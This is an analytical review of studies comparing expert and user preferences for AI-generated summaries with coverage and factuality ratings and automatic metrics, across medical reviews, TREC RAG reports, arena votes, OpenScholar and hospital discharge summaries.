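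Medical text may be especially difficult for these metrics. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which metrics based on entailment and question answering had Spearman correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with human judgments of news summaries, but −0.03 to 0.11 with judgments of biomedical ones. The metrics may be worse at checking medical claims, but noisier ratings or more similar summaries could also lower the correlations. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a metric tested on news will work on its own summaries.

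## Medical literature reviews: clearer summaries preferred despite lower scores

Medical experts have sometimes seemed to prefer summaries that score lower on coverage and factuality. The best-known claim of this kind comes from a study Hsu and colleagues posted in October 2025, which tested whether a language model writes a better medical literature review when it receives the evidence sorted into categories. Sorting the evidence lowered some summaries' ratings for coverage and factuality, yet experts chose those summaries at least as often. The researchers concluded that coverage and factuality may not be the main reasons for experts' preferences.

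### Three ways to present the evidence

The summaries covered 30 topics from Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a medical question and draw an overall conclusion. The topics came from a dataset introduced in *CHIME* (Hsu, Bransom and colleagues, 2024; a different Hsu). Each review in the dataset draws on 15 to 50 studies, about 25 on average. Language models had condensed each study's abstract into a short claim and arranged the claims in a hierarchy of categories. People with backgrounds in biology or medicine had then corrected the hierarchies for 100 topics.

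Suppose the knee trial were one of 25 studies in a review of exercise. The summarizing model could receive the evidence in three ways:

- In the flat version, it receives the 25 claims one after another.
- In the hierarchical version, it receives the claims under headings such as "supervised classes" and "exercise at home".
- In the recursive version, it first summarizes the claims under each of the narrowest headings, then combines those summaries step by step until one text remains.

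Hsu and colleagues asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write a succinct "Conclusion" section for a Cochrane review. All three models are now old. For comparison, the researchers used the main results and authors' conclusions from the abstract of each published review.

Four experts compared pairs of summaries. Two others checked each summary against ten randomly chosen abstracts from the original studies, rated its coverage and factuality from 1 to 5 for each abstract, and averaged the ratings. The table shows both average ratings and the win rate for each of the seven versions.

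| Version | Words | Coverage | Factuality | Overall win rate | Clarity win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, flat | 515 | 3.86 | 3.18 | 0.362 | 0.298 |
| Mistral-7B, model-made hierarchy | 354 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 0.391 | 0.413 |
| Mistral-7B, corrected hierarchy | 301 | 3.81 | 3.27 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| Mistral-7B, recursive with corrected hierarchy | 252 | 3.51 | 2.70 | 0.578 | 0.622 |
| GPT-4, model-made hierarchy | 301 | 3.74 | 3.09 | 0.568 | 0.523 |
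| Claude 3, model-made hierarchy | 195 | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.578 | 0.756 |
| Human-written review abstract | 379 | 3.07 | 2.30 | 0.200 | 0.089 |

With model-made hierarchies, Mistral-7B's summaries scored 0.61 points lower for coverage and 0.56 lower for factuality than the flat version, but their win rate rose slightly. The recursive summaries were also rated lower than the flat ones, yet experts chose them far more often and found them clearer, simpler and easier to understand.

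The rise from 0.362 to 0.391 means very little, because 17 wins in 47 comparisons and 18 wins in 46 differ by a single win. The recursive version's 26 wins in 45 are better evidence. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 17 in 47 and 26 in 45 about 4% of the time. The improvement in clarity, from 14 wins to 28, is much harder to explain by chance.

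Hierarchies didn't help every model. In the same set of comparisons, Claude 3 had a win rate of 0.814 with the flat list, the highest of any version, and 0.578 with the hierarchy. The experts also compared versions from the same model 297 times. In those comparisons, hierarchies helped Mistral-7B most, while the gains in overall preference for GPT-4 and Claude 3 could have been due to chance.

### Did the summaries really get worse?

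The drops in the ratings are uncertain too. A standard error measures how much an average typically varies by chance, and researchers usually look for a difference of about two standard errors. If the ratings of the two versions are independent, the drops in coverage and factuality are about 1.8 and 1.7 standard errors with model-made hierarchies, and about 1.4 and 1.6 for the recursive version. Comparing the ratings topic by topic might be more precise, but Hsu and colleagues don't report such a test.

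They may not have had enough matching topics for one. The paper says the raters covered 27 topics, but its figures suggest they rated fewer summaries of each version. For example, Claude 3's summaries had an average coherence rating of 4.40 with a standard error of 0.40. On a scale from 1 to 5, an error that large can't come from more than about 14 ratings. If the raters saw different topics for different versions, some of the drops could be due to harder topics.

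In the abstract, Hsu and colleagues write that hierarchies "generally preserve" factuality and coverage, but they later use the lower ratings as evidence that experts' preferences depend on something else. If the drops in ratings are too small to count against the hierarchies, they don't show that experts will accept worse content.

Even if the drops are real, the summaries may not have contained more false statements. Because the factuality question started from claims in the source abstracts, a summary that omitted a claim could lose points for both coverage and factuality. The average ratings for the two properties have a correlation of 0.96 across the seven versions in the table, so both ratings may have measured much the same thing.

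Some of the content may have been lost before Mistral-7B started writing. Hsu, Bransom and colleagues report that a typical model-made hierarchy contained only 12.3 claims, about half the average number of studies in a review. Judging by the experts' corrections, the hierarchies included only 54% of the correct assignments of claims to categories. If Mistral-7B received only one such hierarchy, it couldn't have summarized the missing studies, but the raters could still have checked for them.

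Mistral-7B's ratings returned to about the level of the flat version when it used the corrected hierarchies, which fits this explanation. But GPT-4 and Claude 3 got fairly good ratings with model-made hierarchies, so missing claims are probably not the whole explanation.

The corrected hierarchies also somewhat support the researchers' conclusion. They raised Mistral-7B's coverage from 3.25 to 3.81, but its win rate did not improve (0.391 to 0.370). However, in the pairwise task as the paper describes it, experts saw two summaries without the source, so they had little chance of noticing the extra content. The experts who did have the source abstracts never chose between summaries, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a less complete one.

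### The human-written abstracts

The human-written abstracts had the lowest coverage and factuality ratings, and experts chose them least often. Taken alone, these results suggest that experts prefer summaries with higher scores, but the comparison has other problems.

The ratings may have been unfair to the human authors. Suppose a review of 25 exercise trials correctly concludes that exercise reduces knee pain while the classes last, and gives little weight to one small, poorly run trial that found no benefit. A rater who checks the conclusion against that trial's abstract might mark the review down for both coverage and factuality, even though discounting weak evidence is part of a reviewer's job. A model that lists each claim would score higher.

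The human abstracts also had a different purpose. The models wrote short conclusions, while the human text included the main results section, which in a Cochrane abstract covers all the important benefits and harms. Unsurprisingly, experts found the human text more complex. The human abstracts' overall win rate of 0.200 therefore doesn't show that the models were better at the same task.

The human abstracts did best only when the experts chose which summary was more relevant to the topic. They won 26 of 45 of these comparisons, the highest rate of any version. Claude 3's summaries, the shortest in the study, had the lowest rates. Some experts may have taken "relevant" to mean detailed. But the result is hard to interpret because the experts agreed on relevance no better than chance (a kappa of −0.03, compared with 0.38 for overall preference and 0.63 for complexity).

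### Ratings and win rates across the versions

The average ratings and win rates in the table provide a more direct test of the conclusion. Their correlations change sign when the human-written abstracts are left out.

| Correlation with overall win rate | All seven versions | Six generated versions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage rating | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Factuality rating | 0.42 | −0.21 |
| Clarity win rate | 0.95 | 0.90 |

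The human abstracts create most of the positive correlation, as the single bad system did in the earlier example. But the negative correlations aren't evidence that experts prefer worse content. With six versions, the 95% confidence interval for the coverage correlation runs from about −0.86 to 0.75, so the data are compatible with a strong correlation in either direction.

The generated versions may also have been too similar in coverage for this test to work. Their average coverage ratings have a standard deviation of 0.23, while the typical standard error of each average is 0.24. For factuality, the figures are 0.27 and 0.25. Random error alone could therefore produce differences of this size.

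The published table has no expert ratings for Claude 3's or GPT-4's flat summaries. Ratings for Claude 3's would have been especially useful because those summaries were the most popular. If they also had excellent coverage, the correlation could easily become positive.

Clarity correlates much more strongly with preference, and this correlation doesn't depend on the human abstracts. It is the best evidence that clear writing influenced the experts. However, the two measures aren't independent, because the same expert answered both questions about the same pair of summaries, and a general liking for one summary could have decided both answers.

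Length is another possible explanation. Across the nine versions the experts compared, shorter summaries won more often, with a correlation of about −0.75 between length and win rate. The crowd workers who judged news summaries tended to prefer longer ones, but those summaries averaged well under 100 words, whereas Mistral-7B's flat version averaged 515. An expert might welcome more detail in a very short summary but dislike a conclusion that fills a page.

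The recursive version was half that length and also clearer, so we can't tell from the study how much each change helped. A fairer test would compare summaries of the same length that the model generated with and without recursion.

### What the automatic metrics rewarded

Hsu and colleagues also compared the experts' factuality ratings with automatic metrics. ROUGE correlated with the ratings at 0.59 and BERTScore at 0.56. Metrics designed to measure factuality correlated less strongly, including a reversed Pyramid score (which checks the source for the summary's content units), a GPT-4 prompt about faithfulness, and FIZZ.

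This result makes more sense given what each metric measured. The researchers calculated ROUGE-L recall against the source texts instead of a reference summary, which rewards a summary for repeating more of the source. The experts also started from claims in the source. The factuality metrics started from statements in the summary, so omissions alone wouldn't lower factuality scores.

The scores for Mistral-7B show the difference.

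| Mistral-7B version | ROUGE-L recall | BERTScore | Reversed Pyramid | FIZZ, average | Experts' factuality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 3.18 |
| Model-made hierarchy | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 2.62 |
| Recursive | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 2.70 |

With the model-made hierarchy, ROUGE and the experts' ratings fell, but FIZZ and the reversed Pyramid score hardly changed. This could be because the summaries left out more claims without making more false statements, or because the metrics missed new errors. Checking each statement by hand would show which explanation is right.

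All four metrics fell for the recursive version, so a developer who relied on them would have rejected the Mistral-7B version that the experts liked most. Across the eight generated versions that the experts compared, the metrics also correlated negatively with overall win rate, at −0.81 for ROUGE-L recall, −0.82 for BERTScore, −0.87 for the regular Pyramid score and −0.79 for average FIZZ.

These are strong negative correlations, but they come from only three models. The three Mistral-7B versions that weren't recursive had the highest scores on all four metrics and the lowest win rates. Experts may simply have disliked Mistral-7B's long, repetitive style. Still, the metrics gave higher scores to summaries that stayed close to the source, and none of them measured whether a reader would find the summary easy to use.

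### GPT-4 as a simulated expert

Because experts are expensive, Hsu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could replace them. They gave GPT-4 the same summaries and similar questions, either with no examples or, for the pairwise choices, with eight examples of experts' answers. The table compares GPT-4's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another.

| Question (kappa) | Among experts | GPT-4 and experts, no examples | GPT-4 and experts, eight examples |
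|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Clarity | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Understandability | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Relevance | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

GPT-4 seems to have agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, although the researchers used different versions of kappa for the two comparisons. Giving GPT-4 examples lowered this agreement. Like the experts, GPT-4 chose between the summaries without having the source, so a model that matches the experts' choices will also repeat any mistakes they made because they couldn't check the summaries.

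The prompt for the pairwise choices also contained an error. It first defined clarity and complexity correctly, but later explained clarity as whether the summary covers the key claim in the abstract, and complexity as whether the summary accurately reflects that claim. These are the coverage and factuality questions from the rating task, and the prompt didn't include an abstract. GPT-4 may have ignored the wrong definitions, but they make its answers about clarity and complexity less trustworthy.

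When GPT-4 rated summaries against the source abstracts, its ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.63 for coverage and 0.55 for factuality. Its agreement with them on coherence was close to chance (kappa 0.04). However, the paper reports identical GPT-4 averages and standard errors for coverage and factuality for all seven versions. One set is probably a copying mistake, because GPT-4's agreement with the experts differs between the two properties (kappa 0.50 for coverage and 0.35 for factuality).

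How well the experts agreed with each other is unclear for a similar reason. The main text gives a kappa of 0.52 for coverage and 0.69 for factuality, but a footnote about the pilot swaps the two values. Agreement would be reasonable either way, but readers can't tell whether the coverage or the factuality ratings are more reliable.

### An earlier test with Cochrane reviews

In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023), Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues had already found a mismatch between metrics and human judgments of this kind of summary. They studied six systems, most of them from a 2022 competition, that had to write a Cochrane review's conclusion from the abstracts of the studies it covered. All six were older models trained on Cochrane reviews, and none came close to the accuracy of the human authors.

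Two annotators with undergraduate biomedical training compared the generated conclusions with the published ones. They recorded whether the conclusions agreed on the patients, the treatment and the outcome, whether they reported the same direction of effect, and how strongly each stated it. The annotators also judged the fluency of the generated text. Five other people then made 452 comparisons between systems. All five knew about biomedical language processing, but only one had biomedical training.

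Wang and colleagues showed the five raters the published conclusion and asked which summary reflected it more accurately, not which one they preferred. This is closer to a judgment of coverage and factuality than to a free choice. The researchers combined the raters' choices into one ranking of the six systems. The table shows how closely other rankings matched it.

| Ranking based on | Spearman correlation with the raters' ranking |
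|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.71 |
| Agreement on patients, treatment and outcome | 0.54 |
| Automatic matching of patients, treatment and outcome | 0.49 |
| ROUGE | 0.03 |
| Agreement on the direction of effect | 0.03 |
| BERTScore | −0.20 |

The raters seem to have paid more attention to fluency than to whether a treatment worked, even though they were asked about accuracy. The system ITTC-2 came first for fluency and second in the raters' ranking, but last for agreement on the direction of effect. It used the phrase "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" in 65% of its summaries. This wording sounds like a Cochrane conclusion and is often a reasonable guess, but it is a serious mistake when the review found that the treatment works.

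These correlations are also very uncertain. With six systems, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. When Wang and colleagues resampled the comparisons, the new rankings had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the original. The raters also had different priorities. One rater's ranking followed fluency and the match on patients, treatment and outcome. Two raters' rankings followed that match and the direction of effect, and the other two raters' rankings followed almost none of the measures.

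The results for individual summaries are more reliable because there were nearly 600 of them. ROUGE and BERTScore had correlations between −0.04 and 0.04 with every human measure. Automatic matching of patients, treatment and outcome had a correlation of 0.36 with the annotators' judgments of the same elements. The stronger results for ROUGE in the 2025 study are consistent with this, because that study compared summaries with the source texts, while Wang and colleagues compared them with the published conclusions.

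### Experts who valued content

Experts in another study chose summaries for their content when they judged that content directly. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, tested GPT-3.5 and an early version of ChatGPT on 53 Cochrane reviews. The task was easier than combining separate studies, because the models summarized a finished review's abstract without its conclusion. Experts in six medical fields judged each summary's comprehensiveness, consistency with the source and potential for harm, and picked the best and worst summaries.

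Experts preferred the summaries ChatGPT wrote when it received only the review's objectives and main results. They chose these as the best about half the time, mainly because they were the most comprehensive and included more of the important information. These summaries also had the fewest factual inconsistencies. Experts picked summaries as the worst mainly for missing information, made-up content and misinterpretation.

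Length can't explain much of this result, because all the models had to write four sentences and each model's summaries averaged between 95 and 111 words. But the experts had just judged the summaries for completeness and accuracy, which may have made them give those qualities more weight. Their stated reasons may also leave out influences they didn't notice, such as a pleasant style.

The experts in this study also liked the human-written conclusions better than Hsu and colleagues' experts did. They chose the human conclusions as best 34% of the time, compared with 26% for ChatGPT with the longer abstract and 21% for GPT-3.5, even though they found made-up content in 28% of the human conclusions. Tang and colleagues point out that the experts checked these conclusions only against the abstract, and that the full review might support the extra statements, as it did in one case. Readers may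 value reviewers' interpretations in a conclusion, even though a strict factuality check would count them as errors.

A newer study, *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), also found that experts preferred human writing when the humans and the models had similar tasks. Ten specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word answer to a clinical question. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet answered the same questions using abstracts from a medical database. The specialists then judged answers to questions other than their own, without being told who had written them. They started from 10 points and took off one for each flaw.

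| | Specialist | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 |

The specialists chose the human answer as best in 26 of 50 evaluations, nearly twice as often as Sonnet's. The human answers also had the highest average scores for correctness and completeness. But none of the differences from Sonnet in the table was statistically significant, and the correctness scores were almost identical, so counting flaws did little to explain why readers preferred one good answer to another.

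The specialists' comments suggest some reasons. They valued good references, details such as drug doses, and writing that connected the findings of several studies and drew on clinical experience. Some of these could count as coverage only if the list of required points included them. The specialists also identified the human answer 64% of the time, so some may have favored it because they recognized a colleague's work.

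These results make it unlikely that medical experts generally care little about coverage and factuality. Hsu and colleagues show that recursive summarization made a small model's reviews clearer to experts, who chose them more often when they had no source to check. The study suggests but does not establish that experts would accept missing or less accurate content in exchange for clarity.

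## Research reports with citations: coverage against human preference

The medical experts compared summaries of studies that other people had already chosen. A system that writes a research report must also find the evidence. In the 2026 Retrieval-Augmented Generation track at TREC, each system received 119 requests, averaging 83 words each, and searched a collection of about 553 million documents. For each request, it wrote a report of up to 1,024 words, with up to three citations per sentence.

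The organizers scored reports for coverage against lists of nuggets or rubric items. NIST's assessors also compared reports side by side and chose the better one. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* notes that the two methods may favor different reports. Nugget scoring favors reports dense with facts, while a person may also value organization and direct advice.

### Lower coverage, higher preference

Zendel and colleagues entered two systems in the human comparisons. Owa-glm5 ran on GLM-5, which anyone can download, and cost about $0.52 per report. Sol-research-first ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cost about $2.82 per report. Assessors judged 17 topics in Batch 1 and 25 different topics in Batch 2. The table also includes results from DM-Lab, a Yale team. The preference ratings come from a separate Bradley-Terry model for each batch, and the Batch 2 coverage scores use the human-written nuggets.

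| | owa-glm5 | sol-research-first | DM-Lab | Track median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1, vital items covered | 0.853 | 0.892 | 0.536 | 0.716 |
| Batch 1, all items covered | 0.821 | 0.887 | 0.593 | 0.733 |
| Batch 1, preference rating | 1212.8 | 1062.7 | 975 | – |
| Batch 2, vital nuggets covered | 0.550 | 0.684 | 0.461 | 0.488 |
| Batch 2, all nuggets covered | 0.605 | 0.702 | 0.481 | 0.556 |
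| Batch 2, preference rating | 1049.0 | 1124.7 | 940 | – |

In Batch 1, owa-glm5 covered less than sol-research-first, but assessors clearly preferred it. It did better in the comparisons on 13 of the 17 topics, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006). If the ratings use the common leaderboard scale, on which 400 points mean odds of ten to one, owa-glm5 would win about 70% of comparisons with sol-research-first.

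The most striking mismatch between coverage and preference is on topic 68, school safety. The report from sol-research-first fully covered 75% of the vital items and 83% of all items, and no system in the track covered more of the full list. It won six comparisons with other reports, lost six and tied two. The report from owa-glm5 covered 25% of the vital items and 33% of all items, but won 13 comparisons and lost one.

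These percentages would fit a rubric with four vital items and two others. If that was the rubric, the two reports differed by three items. The assessors may have valued content that wasn't on such a short list, or found one report better written.

Topic 68 also accounts for about three quarters of the difference in average vital coverage between the two systems. Across the other 16 topics, their average vital coverage differs by only about 0.01, although their average coverage of all items still differs by about 0.04.

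The Batch 1 difference in vital coverage could easily be chance. Zendel and colleagues used a test that applies the same threshold to every pair of systems. They found no significant difference between sol-research-first and another of their systems that scored 0.102 lower, so the 0.039 gap in Batch 1 can't be significant either. Batch 1 is therefore better evidence that assessors can strongly prefer one of two systems with similar coverage than that they prefer lower coverage.

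The coverage scores may also differ from what a person would have given. People wrote the rubrics, but a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, marked which items each report covered. This model is a newer relative of the one that wrote sol-research-first's reports, which might have raised that system's scores. We have no human coverage ratings for the same reports, so we can't rule out that the scores were wrong.

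Large differences in coverage did match preferences. DM-Lab's system had the lowest coverage of the three in both batches, and the lowest preference rating. But its writing may also have lowered its rating. A program turned separate claims into sentences and joined the sentences in the order it had selected the claims. The team acknowledges that this can produce a list of facts with weak transitions.

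### Why the order reversed

In Batch 2, sol-research-first had both the higher preference rating and the higher coverage. The topic-by-topic comparison was inconclusive (p = 0.110), so the new order could be due to chance. If the change is real, it has at least three possible explanations.

First, the difference in coverage grew from 0.039 to 0.134 for vital items and from 0.066 to 0.097 for all items, so assessors may have found it easier to notice. However, part of this increase came from a single failure on topic 65, about the rules for using AI in hiring. The model owa-glm5 had drafted a 922-word report and was then told in a reviewing step to add a citation to the first sentence and keep the rest. It returned only that sentence, and the program submitted it as the whole report. This 21-word report scored zero for coverage and lost all eight of its comparisons, while sol-research-first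 had full coverage.

Without topic 65, the difference in Batch 2 would be about 0.10 for vital items and 0.06 for all items. The difference for all items would then be slightly smaller than in Batch 1, where assessors preferred owa-glm5.

The assessors' instructions changed too. In Batch 1 they compared whole reports. In Batch 2 they read source documents and wrote nuggets before choosing. Someone who has just listed the important facts is more likely to notice which report omits them, and may also give omissions more weight. This would fit the results, but the topics also changed between batches, and the second set may have suited sol-research-first better under any instructions.

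The organizers could separate these explanations by giving the same pairs of reports to two groups of assessors and having only one group write nuggets first. If that group chose the report with higher coverage more often than the other group did, the instructions would be the likely cause. Within each group, comparing topics with large and small differences in coverage would show how much the size of the difference matters.

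### Easier reading as an explanation

Zendel and colleagues looked for other reasons why assessors preferred owa-glm5 in Batch 1.

| Average over the 17 topics | owa-glm5 | sol-research-first |
|---|---|---|
| Words per report | 805.3 | 951.2 |
| Words per sentence | 21.8 | 34.9 |
| Different sources cited | 16.6 | 28.9 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 15.7 | 22.2 |

The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

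grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.

A grade of 15.7 corresponds to the later years of college, and 22.2 is beyond most doctoral programs. Sentence length accounts for about 5.1 of the 6.5 grades between the systems. The formula doesn't measure whether the argument is clear or the paragraphs are well ordered, and splitting a long sentence in two lowers the grade even if the text is no easier to follow.

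Assessors plausibly got tired of 35-word sentences, but the data don't establish this. If readability decided their choices, owa-glm5 should have had its biggest leads on the topics where its readability advantage was largest. The correlation between lead and readability advantage was only 0.27 (p = 0.30). With 17 topics, a correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

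A more basic problem is that owa-glm5's reports were easier to read on all 17 topics, so any other consistent difference between the two systems' reports, such as tone, structure or handling of uncertainty, would explain the preferences equally well. Researchers could settle this by rewriting sol-research-first's reports in shorter sentences with the same facts and citations, then asking assessors to choose again.

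Length doesn't explain the choices either. owa-glm5's report was shorter on 15 of the 17 topics, but the difference in length correlated only weakly with the difference in preference (−0.15). Length was more closely related to coverage, especially when coverage was scored with the automatic nuggets. A developer who tried to raise the automatic score might therefore produce longer reports that assessors like no better. Longer reports don't always cover more, though, since DM-Lab's averaged 996 words, close to the limit, and still covered less than the median.

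These results concern two systems from one team, and the judges were TREC assessors, not specialists in school safety or employment law. A specialist might have noticed the missing items on topic 68 or thought the rubric listed the wrong ones.

### Nuggets and the public's votes

A much larger comparison found that people usually preferred the answer with more nuggets. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) used votes from 5,103 single-question comparisons on *Search Arena*, the public website where people compare answers from models that search the web. For each comparison, GPT-4.1 read the two answers and passages from the web pages they had used, wrote about 12 nuggets, and checked which nuggets each answer contained. To score each answer, the researchers counted nuggets of any importance and gave credit for partial support. They called a comparison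 a tie if the two scores differed by no more than 0.07.

| Result when the user chose a winner | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nugget score favored the same answer | 1,862 | 53.6% |
| Nugget score favored the other answer | 817 | 23.5% |
| Nugget scores tied | 796 | 22.9% |

The reported agreement was 54.7% when the first answer won and 52.5% when the second won. These figures count every nugget tie as a failure, which helps explain why they look close to guessing. When the nugget scores favored one answer, it was the user's choice about 70% of the time. This is similar to the result for expert annotators, who agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties, in a check of 100 *Search Arena* votes.

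Some disagreements arose because a request could mean several things. One user typed only "Potatoes". One answer covered the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other varieties and cooking methods. The first had the higher nugget score, but the user chose the second. Nobody could have told from a general list of facts about potatoes that this user wanted to cook them. The losing answer had the higher nugget score in 19% of comparisons with ambiguous requests and 15% of those with requests that required a lot of knowledge, though a difference of this size could be chance.

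The agreement also doesn't prove that people were choosing coverage. The nuggets came partly from the answers, so adding facts to an answer could raise its score. Using only the two answers, without the web pages, gave almost the same agreement, 54.8% and 52.4%. Longer answers have room for more facts, and the study didn't adjust for length.

*Search Arena*'s analysis suggests that these voters prefer longer answers. In its model of the votes, the coefficient for length was 0.334, so a one-unit lead in length on the study's normalized scale would raise an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to 58%. The coefficient was only 0.156 for requests to look up a fact, so people seem to want extra length less when they need a single date or name.

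### Researchers' votes

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar analysis on 20,832 votes in *SciArena*, where researchers compare answers about scientific literature.

| Feature of the answer | *Search Arena* (public) | *SciArena* (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the text | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting citations) |

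Length and citation count seem to have mattered less to researchers. Even the small coefficient for length may partly reflect content, because Hou and colleagues found no clear effect of length after adjusting for content.

Unlike the public, researchers were less likely to choose an answer with more unsuitable citations. This is some evidence that experts prefer more factual answers, since the score measures whether the cited papers support the text. But a model that cites papers badly may also write worse answers in other ways. The result also depends on how accurately a language model, o4-mini, classified the citations.

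When a second researcher from a similar field judged 400 of *SciArena*'s comparisons, they agreed with the original vote 82% of the time (a kappa of 0.76). Zhao and colleagues read 200 comparisons, mostly in engineering, involving o3, the top-ranked model at the time. They attributed its success to more detail about the cited papers, precise terminology, clear structure and broader coverage. In 100 cases where strong models had done badly, they found that common faults included missing detail and claims that conflicted with the cited papers. They don't report how often each reason applied, so we can't tell from these readings whether coverage mattered more than structure.

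### Experts who chose the fuller answer

The clearest case of experts preferring higher coverage is in *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that searches scientific papers and writes cited answers to literature-review questions. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, and answered them without help from a language model. They spent an average of 56 minutes on each. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with answers from three systems, and none judged a question they had written.

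Two of the three systems used OpenScholar, one with a small model (8B) and the other with GPT-4o. The third was GPT-4o without search. The experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 on three properties, then chose between the model's answer and the human one. A program measured citation accuracy, which reflects whether the citations support the text.

| | GPT-4o alone | OpenScholar-8B | OpenScholar with GPT-4o |
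|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4.06 | 4.30 | 4.38 |
| Coverage, compared with human answers | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Organization | 4.63 | 3.82 | 4.47 |
| Relevance | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.30 |
| Citation accuracy (out of 100) | 0.7 | 42.8 | 37.5 |
| Experts preferred the model's answer | 31.9% | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| Experts preferred the human answer | 54.2% | 36.9% | 23.2% |

Of the three rated properties, only coverage ranks the systems in the same order as the experts' preferences. GPT-4o on its own had the best organization and relevance but won least often. OpenScholar-8B's answers were less organized and less relevant than the human ones, yet the experts chose them more often, apparently because they contained more. In the medical-review study, by contrast, clarity predicted preference and coverage did not. With only three systems, though, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six.

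The experts also mentioned coverage most often when they explained their choices. Asai and colleagues examined 59 explanations and found coverage in 29%, relevance in 23%, organization in 12% and citations in 9%. Coverage led relevance by only three or four explanations.

Length is again a possible explanation, because OpenScholar's answers were on average at least twice as long as the human ones. *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*, a Times Higher Education article on a later version of the study, gives averages of 1,447 and 706 words for the two OpenScholar systems and 424 for the experts.

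To test whether length explained the experts' preferences, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar's answers to 50 of the questions. The shortened answers averaged 333 words, and experts preferred them or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full answers. Length alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the earlier results. But GPT-4o may also have improved the writing while shortening the answers, and the researchers don't report wins and ties separately.

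The test also raises doubts about the coverage ratings. The shortened answers scored 4.6 for coverage, compared with 4.38 for the full ones, even though cutting more than half of an answer can't add content. The 50 questions may have been easier than the rest, or the experts may have rated coverage higher when the main points were easier to find. They may also have given higher coverage ratings to answers they liked overall. TREC's coverage scores avoid this last problem because they don't come from the person who picks the preferred answer.

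The study provides much less evidence about factuality. GPT-4o on its own had almost no accurate citations on these 108 questions, and in a separate test 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine didn't exist. The experts still rated 70% of its answers as useful and preferred nearly a third of them to a colleague's. Asai and colleagues caution that the experts may have paid more attention to the overall writing than to factual correctness or citations. The experts spent an average of five minutes on each evaluation, which is hardly enough time to look up the papers.

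## Doctors, lawyers and science editors judging summaries

A patient's next doctor uses the hospital's discharge summary to learn what happened during the stay and what care the patient still needs. Doctors who judge these summaries know how they would use them, and in some studies they could check them against the patient's notes. This gave them a better chance of noticing faults than the OpenScholar judges, who worked quickly. Lawyers and science writers have judged summaries of their own material in a similar way.

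### Shorter discharge summaries

Two studies compared discharge summaries written by doctors with generated ones for the same patients. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, studied 292 hospital stays in Groningen, the Netherlands. Two clinicians from a group of eight rated each pair. They didn't know which version GPT-4o had written or have access to the patient's record.

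*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries written by physicians and by the older GPT-4 Turbo for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Twenty-two doctors judged them blind. All 22 rated the summaries, and the 14 who worked in hospitals also checked both versions for errors against the notes from the stay. The other eight worked in primary care or nursing facilities, which receive many discharge summaries.

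| Rating (out of 5 unless noted) | Groningen, model | Groningen, doctor | San Francisco, model | San Francisco, doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Conciseness | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Coherence | – | – | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Overall | 14 out of 15 | 14 out of 15 | 3.67 | 3.77 |

The Groningen figures are medians and the San Francisco figures are averages. In both studies, the model's summaries were less complete but more concise than the doctors', and the overall ratings didn't clearly differ. The model's summaries in the Groningen study averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the doctors'. The San Francisco reviewers also chose between the versions and showed no clear preference (p = 0.27).

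Mehri and colleagues calculated the Groningen totals by adding the ratings for completeness, correctness and conciseness, so a point gained for conciseness cancels a point lost for completeness. The clinicians didn't choose those weights or pick a favorite summary, so the equal totals don't show that they would accept less complete summaries in exchange for shorter ones.

The two reviewers judged whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use. Both trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries but only 85.3% of the model's, a difference too large to be chance. Both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the doctors'. They seem to have based trust more on whether a summary met a minimum standard than on the sum of its merits. A summary that omits the treatment plan may fail that standard, however concise it is.

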